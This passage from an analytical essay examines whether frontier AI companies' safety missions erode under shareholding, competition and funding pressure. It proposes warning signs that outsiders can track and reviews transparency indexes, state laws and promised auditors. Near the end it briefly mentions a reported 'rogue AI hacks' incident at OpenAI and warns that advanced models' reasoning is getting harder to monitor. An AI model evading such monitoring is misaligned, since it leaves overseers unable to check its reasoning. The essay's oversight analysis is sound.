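2. The company can't replace these researchers and suppliers, so they could cripple it by leaving.
3. Owning shares makes them want riskier and more profitable decisions.
4. Nobody with similar power pushes the other way.

Staff own valuable shares. OpenAI's value almost tripled in the year before employees sold some of their shares in early 2024. On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo wrote in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many employees were about to become millionaires, if not billionaires. But Anthropic now has enough money to pay people in cash, so it could stop creating superstakeholders. The premise fits Google DeepMind less well, because the value of Alphabet's shares depends on many other businesses.

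Some suppliers and staff are very hard to replace. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. But being hard to replace is not enough on its own to give them power. Google refused to give DeepMind independence even though the laboratory's researchers could have found jobs elsewhere. OpenAI's staff had more power in 2023 because they threatened to leave together and had somewhere to go.

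The claim that owning shares changes what people want is more doubtful, although the reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose a cautious plan is certain to raise a company's value by 10 per cent, while a risky plan has an even chance of tripling its value or bankrupting it. Employees with only a salary would prefer the cautious plan, since they would lose their jobs if the company went bankrupt. Shareholders would get 1.5 times their money on average from the risky plan, against 1.1 times from the cautious one.

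The petition "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for ways to slow AI development, seems to contradict this. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a first-day count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. Nearly half of the signatures came from Anthropic, less than four months before the listing that would make many of its employees rich. The post noted that xAI was absent, but Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) soon listed it among the signatories' employers.

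But the petition did not ask anyone to give up much. Nolan explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the signatories wanted the American government to help build tools for slowing development later, if necessary. A slowdown that binds every company would cost shareholders far less than one that binds only theirs. Critics quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) suspected that the leading companies wanted to keep competitors out, in which case signing could even be profitable.

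Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the signatories were not defying their employers either. Most employees had not signed, though that does not mean they disagreed.

The petition therefore refutes the claim that staff with shares always push for speed, but not the narrower claim that they resist caution when it would make their own company lose its position. Anthropic's delay in November is only a weak test of the narrower claim. There is no public sign of a staff revolt, but the share price rose that day, so the delay hadn't yet cost employees anything. The best evidence for the narrower claim is still OpenAI's crisis in 2023, although staff then also feared that the company would collapse. The chapter concedes that it "can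 only speculate" about whether the board misjudged the staff's power.

The premise that nobody resists commercial pressure has held up worst. Two attorneys general made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control. In 2026, OpenAI researchers used the leverage of being hard to replace to push the company towards supporting regulation, even though many of them presumably own shares.

A company could test the theory properly by using the chapter's proposals, giving researchers more shares if it met safety targets and fewer if it had accidents. This incentive would work poorly for dangers that appear a decade later, because such shares usually pay out after about three years. But if researchers with these contracts pressed for fast releases as hard as anyone else, owning ordinary shares would not be the reason for that pressure.

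### Different legal forms, similar conduct

If the pressure comes from people the company can't do without, its legal form may not matter much. According to an analysis published by ECGI, a corporate governance research network, giving control to a nonprofit or a trust mainly rearranges formal control. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, the law professor Lévesque compared the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct, and likewise concluded that the companies "ultimately converge towards for-profit goals".

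All three companies have raised or spent enormous sums, sold products and raced to release better models. Whether that amounts to convergence depends on how much weight one gives exceptions such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of legal structure, because all three companies face the same competitors and need the same chips. If an ordinary company and a public benefit corporation both release a model early, the public benefit form may have had no effect, or it may have prevented something worse. Anthropic's operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which Lévesque cites as part of the financial pressure, was less than 4 cents per dollar of revenue, and a company with Anthropic's cash could sustain losses at that rate for years.

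Legal form made a difference at OpenAI in 2025. The attorneys general could object to its first restructuring plan because they supervise charities, and they would have had no such power over an ordinary company. By contrast, nobody stopped xAI from ending its status as a benefit corporation. A legal form seems to protect a mission better when it gives an outsider the power to intervene.

Lévesque expects stock market listings to make companies even less willing to put their missions before profit. But *Coming Soon* (2026), a summary of the report's findings, adds that shareholder campaigns and securities law give outsiders new ways to hold a listed company to its promises. OpenAI may soon test Lévesque's prediction. One critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made a listing difficult, the company might ask the attorneys general to change their agreement with it. If the attorneys general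 agreed to weaken the nonprofit's control so that the shares would sell for more, Lévesque's thesis would look much stronger.

### A study of ethics under competition

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using company documents, public statements and news reports. It examined each company's ethics structures, whether they could influence decisions, how much competition the company faced, whether staff could get a concern acted on, and what happened in the end. Frimpong found that all four companies had visible ethics structures with much less authority than their prominence suggested, and attributed this to competition, which shortened the time for review and made speed more valuable.

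This resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, but the study adds competition as a cause. It can't show that competition is the cause, because its criteria for choosing companies included both strong competition and a documented dispute over governance or ethics. It therefore can't show how often such disputes occur at companies that face little competition, or how many companies facing strong competition avoid them.

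The evidence is also uneven. Frimpong admits that Microsoft shows less sign of conflict, but still counts the company as part of the pattern. Much of the evidence about Google concerns the dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, which happened well before ChatGPT set off the race to release chatbots. If anything, that suggests that ethics staff could lose influence without such a race. One person did all the coding, there were no interviews, and the study leaves out Anthropic and xAI. The study is useful for understanding how safety staff can lose arguments, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

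### Competition without erosion

Competition could explain much of the companies' conduct even if no company's mission had eroded. Suppose a company would give up $50 million to remove a certain risk, and could remove it by delaying a model for a month, at a cost of $10 million in lost sales. The company would delay the model. If a rival then appeared and raised the cost of the same delay to $80 million, the company would release on time, even though it would still give up $50 million to remove the risk. Its mission would have eroded only if that $50 million had fallen.

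Two such companies might both prefer to wait a month if the other waited too, but neither will wait alone. "Pacing the Frontier", which company staff signed, describes this problem when it says that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. A new company with 50 employees would face the same choice, so this explanation does not depend on a theory of how organisations age.

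Some of the companies' behaviour fits very well with the theory that competitive pressure weakens safety commitments. Google held back its chatbots until OpenAI released one. Anthropic's current promises to delay depend explicitly on what its competitors are doing.

Competition explains other decisions poorly. Google absorbed DeepMind's health division in 2018 and ended talks on DeepMind's independence in 2021, both before ChatGPT's release. xAI gained no obvious advantage over its rivals by dropping its benefit corporation status. Google and xAI also published safety reports weeks after releasing the models. Competition can explain a hurried launch but not the delay afterwards, because finishing a report on a model already on sale doesn't let a rival get ahead.

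The companies also exaggerate how little they can do alone. When the petition came out, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky answered, "They could just stop," The Next Web reported. OpenAI and Anthropic each later unilaterally delayed some of their training, though only for weeks.

Competition and resource dependence also work together. In 2024 Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* argued that AI start-ups were becoming more like big technology companies because of the cost of new models, "not because the culture has changed". It predicted that the leading companies would each need around $100 billion and could get it only by looking normal to investors or joining a company that was already rich. In this account, competition determines how much money a company needs, and that need gives investors power over it.

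A binding agreement between the companies, or a long lead for one of them, would ease competitive pressure and show whether a company still wanted to be careful. Timing can also help distinguish competition from erosion. If competition is the cause, safety promises should weaken after a rival's advance, whereas erosion caused by growth itself should weaken them as the company gets bigger, even when no rival is close.

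Safety measures that take little time or money may be the most useful evidence, because competition should hardly affect them. A company that won't delay a launch but still publishes its test results promptly and lets staff talk to outside experts is probably responding to its rivals. If it gives up these easier measures too, competition isn't enough to explain its behaviour.

### Priorities that were mixed from the start

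A safety mission can't erode if it was never strong, and the founders' motives were mixed. The Harvard chapter discusses whether OpenAI's founders were ever really committed to safe development, and finds no easy answer. Altman said Musk had wanted control of the company. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI largely over safety, had helped lead its work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that preceded ChatGPT. Some former employees told Nolan that personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei also contributed to the split.

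A founder's mixed motives can later look like erosion of the company's mission. A founder who wants both safety and success doesn't have to choose between them while the company has no product. When growth brings the two into conflict and the founder chooses success, observers conclude that the founder has changed, but the founder may have preferred success all along.

To tell the difference, one would need to know what the founders gave up for safety when they didn't have to. OpenAI's 2019 cap on profits is one example, though the cap was so high that OpenAI gave up little. DeepMind's insistence on an ethics board is a better example because it gave Google a reason to offer less or walk away. Private messages from those years would also help, because if the founders were as worried about safety in private as in public, a later change would more likely be real.

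However, a company's mission can erode even if none of its leaders changes their mind. Suppose ten people run a laboratory, and five of them would put safety first in a serious conflict. After a few lost arguments, three of those five leave. Two of the remaining seven would put safety first, a fall from 50 per cent to 29 per cent. This is roughly what critics think happened at OpenAI, which lost Anthropic's founders, then Sutskever and Leike. For people relying on the company's promises, the effect is the same as if the leaders had stopped caring about safety.

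If a company's priorities were always mixed and nobody had left, we would expect it to make the same choice each time those priorities conflicted to the same degree. If departures caused the change, its choices should shift soon after particular people leave, even when the risk and the competition stay the same.

### How much four companies can tell us

Even if the missions of all four companies had eroded, we couldn't conclude that erosion is nearly certain. Suppose that each company with a safety mission independently has the same chance, *p*, of losing it. The probability that all four lose theirs is then *p*⁴. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval excludes any value of *p* so low that this would happen less than 2.5 per cent of the time. Since 0.4⁴ is about 0.026, the interval runs from about 40 per cent to 100 per cent, which includes values of *p* at which most safety missions would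 survive.

Counting all four missions as eroded is also the worst case, and the evidence for it is weak. xAI may never have had much of a safety mission to lose. Leaving it out gives three out of three, and the interval widens to between 29 and 100 per cent. If we keep xAI but decide that Anthropic's mission has survived, the count is three out of four and the interval is 19 to 99 per cent.

These calculations assume that the companies are independent of one another, which they aren't. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk helped to found both OpenAI and xAI. All four companies compete for the same researchers, and the Pentagon asked all of them for similar terms. If ChatGPT's success pushed all four in the same direction, we have learned much more about the effect of that one shock than about how companies behave in general. If the four companies provide only as much information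 as two independent ones, the interval would be 16 to 100 per cent.

The sample also leaves out companies that might have kept their promises. A laboratory that refused investors to protect its mission would probably have fallen behind, and few people would now be studying whether its mission had eroded. Studying only the leading companies therefore probably overstates how often safety missions erode across the industry. The sample is less misleading about the companies that build the most dangerous models, because any newcomer to that group will need similar amounts of money and face the same rivals.

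## Warning signs that outsiders can monitor

A sample of four closely related companies is not enough to estimate how often safety missions erode, but outsiders can still monitor a single company for warning signs. The table lists nine possible signs.

| Sign | What change counts | Mechanism | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker safety framework | A firm promise becomes conditional, or a threshold rises as a model nears it | Competition, or leaders putting the company's survival first | Version histories, archived web pages | Testing led to a better rule |
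| Weaker outside control | Managers, founders or investors gain power over the people who could stop a release | Leaders escape a check on them | Charters, securities filings, state records | The old arrangement didn't work |
| Growing dependence | A funder or supplier becomes hard to replace, or a contract makes delay more expensive | Resource dependence | Securities filings, contract announcements | Nobody else could supply enough |
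| Lower rank for safety leaders | The head of safety no longer reports to the chief executive, or can't hold back a model | Safety staff lose arguments they used to win | Staff announcements, safety frameworks | Specialists moved closer to the engineers |
| Departures of safety staff | Senior safety staff leave faster than other senior staff | The most committed people leave first | Public posts, professional networking sites | Rivals pay more |
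| Limits on staff speech | New penalties for criticism or for talking to outside experts | Decoupling, where policies are mainly for show | Court records, leaked agreements, dismissals | The company is protecting trade secrets |
| Late safety reports | The public can use a model before the report is out | Decoupling | Release dates and report dates | The release was a limited trial |
| Narrower safety research | Fewer papers cover severe risks, or unflattering results disappear | Commercial priorities replace the original ones | Published papers | The findings would help attackers |
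| Contradictory lobbying | The company opposes a law requiring what it has promised | Operative goals differ from official ones | Lobbying records, letters to legislators, political donations | The bill was badly drafted |

Mission statements aren't on the list because rewording one costs almost nothing, as OpenAI's tax filings showed.

Several of the signs can't be interpreted without a comparison. For example, losing four of 20 senior safety researchers in a year is less alarming if the company also lost 30 of its 150 other senior researchers, because both groups then left at the same rate of 20%.

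### How much one sign should change your mind

Suppose a warning sign appears in 80 per cent of companies whose safety missions are eroding and 30 per cent of companies whose missions are sound. Among 100 companies of each kind, 110 would show the sign, and 80 of those would have eroding missions. An observer who initially thought a company was equally likely to be either kind should therefore raise their estimate that its mission is eroding from 50 per cent to about 73 per cent after seeing the sign.

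If the company doesn't show the sign, suspicion should fall to 22 per cent, because only 20 of the 90 companies without it have eroding missions. The result also depends on the initial suspicion, so someone who started at 20 per cent should reach only 40 per cent after seeing the sign.

A second sign that is just as informative, and independent of the first, would raise the probability of erosion from 73 to 88 per cent. Of the 80 eroding companies that showed the first sign, 64 would also show the second, compared with nine of the 30 sound ones. But signs often have a common cause. If a safety team's leader resigns, for example, the company may merge the team into another department because nobody is left to run it. Suppose that among companies showing the first sign, 90 per cent of the eroding ones and 70 per cent of the sound ones also show the second. That leaves 72 eroding and 21 sound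 companies, so the probability rises only to 77 per cent.

Someone using the list can easily count the same event twice. When Ilya Sutskever lost his seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, outside control weakened and a safety leader lost rank. These changes match two signs on the list but are largely one piece of evidence.

Nobody has measured the real percentages for any of the nine signs. The innocent explanations for each sign give a rough idea of how often sound companies would show it. If 60 per cent of sound companies showed the sign instead of 30 per cent, seeing it would raise a suspicion of 50 per cent to only 57 per cent.

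### Testing the list backwards

The next table compares the list with dated events at the four companies. An event counts as a loss for safety if the company did something it had promised not to do, withdrew an important protection, or withheld promised resources from safety work.

| Sign | When it appeared | Nearest relevant decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker framework | OpenAI drops its ban on military use, January 2024 | It wins a Pentagon contract about 18 months later |
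| Weaker framework | Anthropic widens the exception to its promise to pause, October 2024 | It withdraws the promise 16 months later |
| Weaker framework | Google deletes its weapons pledge, February 2025 | It signs a classified Pentagon deal 14 months later |
| Weaker framework | Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause, February 2026 | It narrows a threshold in July, but delays a model in November |
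| Weaker outside control | OpenAI's board loses to staff and Microsoft, November 2023 | OpenAI breaks up its Superalignment team six months later |
| Weaker outside control | xAI gives up its benefit status, May 2024 | It releases Grok 4 without a safety report 14 months later |
| Weaker outside control | Anthropic's founders gain a majority of the general vote, November 2026 | Anthropic delays a model within two weeks |
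| Growing dependence | Google buys DeepMind, 2014 | Google deletes its weapons pledge 11 years later |
| Lower rank for safety leaders | OpenAI reportedly breaks up its Preparedness team, July 2026 | It slows one model in August and shelves another in September |
| Departures | Sutskever and Jan Leike leave OpenAI, May 2024 | Managers had already refused their team computing power |
| Departures | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic delays a model two months later |
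| Limits on speech | The public learns of OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | OpenAI breaks up Superalignment the same month |
| Limits on speech | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, October 2026 | No known decision in which safety lost by early December |
| Late safety report | Google publishes one about three weeks late, spring 2025 | It had deleted its weapons pledge in February |
| Contradictory lobbying | OpenAI opposes a California safety bill, August 2024 | It had broken up Superalignment three months earlier |

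Six of these 15 signs came before a decision that went against safety. Four came in the same month as such a decision or after it. Another four have not been followed by one, but they all date from the second half of 2026, so one could still follow. The remaining sign, Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise, could be classified either way, depending on whether one counts the narrower threshold or the delayed model.

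Weakened frameworks have the best record as a warning sign, partly because a company usually removes a rule before doing what the rule forbids. They gave outsiders more than a year's notice in all three clear cases. Changes in control have a worse record because they show who can decide but not what they will decide. Dependence on a funder is better understood as a standing condition than as a warning, because a sign that comes 11 years early doesn't help anyone decide when to act.

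Departures tend to come late, because people resign after losing an argument, but they can still alert outsiders to a decision the company made in private. OpenAI's exit agreements were even less useful as a warning, because they had kept people quiet for years before outsiders heard of them. A public record helps only if somebody reads it, and hardly anyone did when xAI changed its legal status.

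Signs can also conflict. In the same month that it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic gave its staff new ways to report possible breaches of its safety policy and a way to ask about them informally, according to its log of policy updates. An observer who looked only at the framework would have missed that staff had gained better ways to raise concerns.

This test makes the list look better than it is, because the events helped to suggest the signs. Long gaps between sign and event also make a match likely by chance. Suppose a company decides against safety at random times, once every 18 months on average. The chance of at least one such decision in the 16 months after any given date is 1 − e^(−16/18), or about 59 per cent, so a meaningless sign would seem to predict one more often than not. Within six months the chance is 28 per cent, so OpenAI's six-month gap is slightly stronger evidence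 than Anthropic's 16-month one.

A fairer test would specify the warning sign, the outcome and the deadline in advance. For example, one could predict now that OpenAI's dismissals will lead it to cut outside evaluators' access by October 2027, and then check whether a company that dismissed nobody also cuts access by that date. If both companies cut access, or neither does, the dismissals weren't much of a warning.

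### What existing monitors measure

Several groups already score AI companies, but mostly on what the companies choose to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the American government. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a point wherever a company's own documents showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53 per cent overall but 17 per cent on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 companies scored zero.

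A zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it kept good security secret. Most of the promises didn't require companies to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies control their own scores by deciding what to disclose. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, on evidence up to the end of 2024, the year it broke up its Superalignment team and the public learned of its exit agreements. The score may summarise OpenAI's documents fairly, but it would have been a poor guide to whether the company's safety mission was eroding.

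Ratings of safety frameworks have a similar limit. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, which makes it hard to tell whether a safety leader has lost rank.

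These ratings can track changes in wording, but the reasons for a change are harder to score. Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders can't easily tell a weakened promise from a sensible adaptation unless companies publish change logs and explain their reasons. Even a published log may be incomplete. Anthropic's list of notable changes omitted the wider exception of 2024, so anyone monitoring frameworks should compare the full texts.

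The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, covers more of the signs in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI failed.

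Two of the findings matter more here than the overall grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. At Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the leaders' reassuring public statements didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. This mismatch is the lobbying sign in the table. The reviewers also couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

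The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's security incident in July or the delays that followed. Its grades measure a company's performance against a fixed standard, not whether the company has changed. A company could fall from excellent to good and still outrank one that had improved from terrible to poor. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the best grade in any category was a B+ for sharing information, while the best for existential safety was a D+, which suggests that publishing documents is easier than having a convincing plan for controlling very powerful AI.

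*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average transparency score for developers of foundation models (large models adapted to many tasks) had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added questions about data and monitoring and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges the change in criteria but reports large falls at individual companies, such as Meta's from 60 to 31. Scoring the same companies on the questions that appeared in both years would show how much of the fall is real.

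Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports, while the index's staff wrote the reports on Anthropic, xAI and four others, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power, but that secrecy is weak evidence of whether they would delay releasing a dangerous model.

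*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the subjects of published research. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six universities, from January 2020 to March 2025, and uses an AI model to identify the 1,178 on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems such as bias in products already on sale. Only 4 per cent of their papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical use, misinformation or persuasion.

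The figure for universities was only 6 per cent, though, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. Safety and reliability papers also made up 18 per cent of the companies' output, compared with 13 per cent of the universities'. Someone mainly worried about losing control of AI might welcome the move towards alignment. The study mainly compares companies and universities as groups, so it can't show whether any one company changed its research before a particular decision.

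### What the law makes companies reveal

Some signs no longer depend on voluntary disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). This requirement is close to the change log Stelling and colleagues wanted. However, the law doesn't define "material modification", so a company could decide that its change was too small to count.

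The law should also make late safety reports rarer. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that developers must post a report before they make a new frontier model available to others. This applies to developers of any size, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must cover catastrophic risks in full. Google would probably have struggled to justify its 2025 delay under this rule. Since releasing a report late can now break the law, a thin report on launch day may become a better warning sign than a late one.

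Much of the most useful information goes to officials. Under California's AI safety law, developers send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents, but the public doesn't automatically see either. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of employees who qualify for the law's whistleblower protection, making it narrower than its supporters first proposed.

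New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates a state office to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also file a statement, which must name the owners if the company is privately held, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. This could help outsiders track who controls OpenAI if the state publishes the statements. But developers renew them only every two years, and legislators removed a requirement to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois has passed a similar law.

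The fines are small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. These laws will probably influence companies more through embarrassment, lawsuits and better-informed legislators than through fines.

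In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Officials, but not outsiders, can then compare a company's private explanations with its public ones.

Securities law gives the public more information. Anthropic's prospectus showed who elects its directors and which shares carry votes. As a listed company, Anthropic must now report its finances every quarter, disclose when a single customer provides a tenth or more of its revenue, and announce the departure of a director or top executive within four business days. A head of safety usually doesn't count as a top executive, so the company may not have to announce that departure. OpenAI has no listed shares, but its foundation must file a public tax return that names its directors and describes its activities. The return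 can come out more than ten months after the year it covers, so it is more useful for checking existing suspicions than as an early warning.

### What the promised auditors could add

In September 2026 six companies, including all four considered here (SpaceX signed for xAI), promised the White House that they would set up four layers of checks: internal controls, a team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards ready by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The promises are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

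Auditors could see things that aren't in any public document. Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off for 11 months in work with contractors, and auditors might have noticed sooner. With access to test results and launch schedules, they could also check whether a bad result ever changes a release date, which would be better evidence than any of the nine signs. But an auditor whose task is to check that controls work may not ask how much revenue the company would give up for safety.

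Auditors can also become dependent on a single client. An auditor that earned 90 per cent of its fees from one laboratory would score at least 0.81 on the concentration index, and might hesitate to write a report that could lose it the client. Outsiders should therefore ask who can dismiss the auditor, what it may publish, and whether the company has replaced an auditor after a critical report. Expertise is also scarce. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California needs to strengthen its ability to assess AI companies. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

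California has passed two laws that may help. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. In November, experts advising the state also recommended compulsory independent testing, both during training and before release, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Compulsory testing would make auditors less dependent on the goodwill of the companies they examine, but it isn't yet law.

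### How companies can pass without changing

Once companies know which signs outsiders monitor, they can improve those signs without changing their conduct. A company can publish a safety report on launch day but make it only two pages long. It can give its head of safety a grander title and a seat in senior meetings, but no power to stop a release. It can publish more papers on making models follow instructions, which count as safety research and also improve the product. It can also keep a safety threshold but interpret it so generously that no model ever crosses it.

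Companies can make these adjustments in good faith, since staff who know that critics count safety papers may sincerely think that more papers are an improvement. But each adjustment makes the sign less useful, because more eroding companies then look sound. In the earlier example, if eroding companies learned to hide the sign until only 40 per cent of them showed it, its absence would lower a suspicion of 50 per cent to 46 per cent instead of 22.

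The best signs are about as hard to fake as to produce honestly. For example, a company can't easily pretend to give an outside body the power to stop a release, because that body might use it. It also helps to pair a sign that is easy to fake with a harder one, such as whether a safety report came out on time and whether any result in it led the company to change its plans.

### What stays out of sight

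OpenAI refused its safety team computing power, and outsiders learned of this only because insiders spoke to a journalist. Any company could be refusing similar requests, overruling warnings, or using models internally that it never sells, without outsiders knowing. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they handle the risks of internal use, but a general explanation won't reveal particular decisions.

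Technical choices can matter as much as launches. Korbak and colleagues warn that the reasoning of the most advanced models is getting harder to monitor, and want companies to avoid designs that would make monitoring harder still. The public heard about one design that might do so through a leak, which the three say did not come from them. A company could adopt such a design without editing its framework, losing a safety leader or publishing a report late.

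Some of the secrecy comes from governments, as with the Pentagon's classified use of Google's models. The federal government also reviews new frontier models under a voluntary framework. It had not published the framework by September 2026, when advocacy groups asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). If a company refused a request from officials to fix a model, outsiders would need to know, but under a confidential process they might never hear of it.
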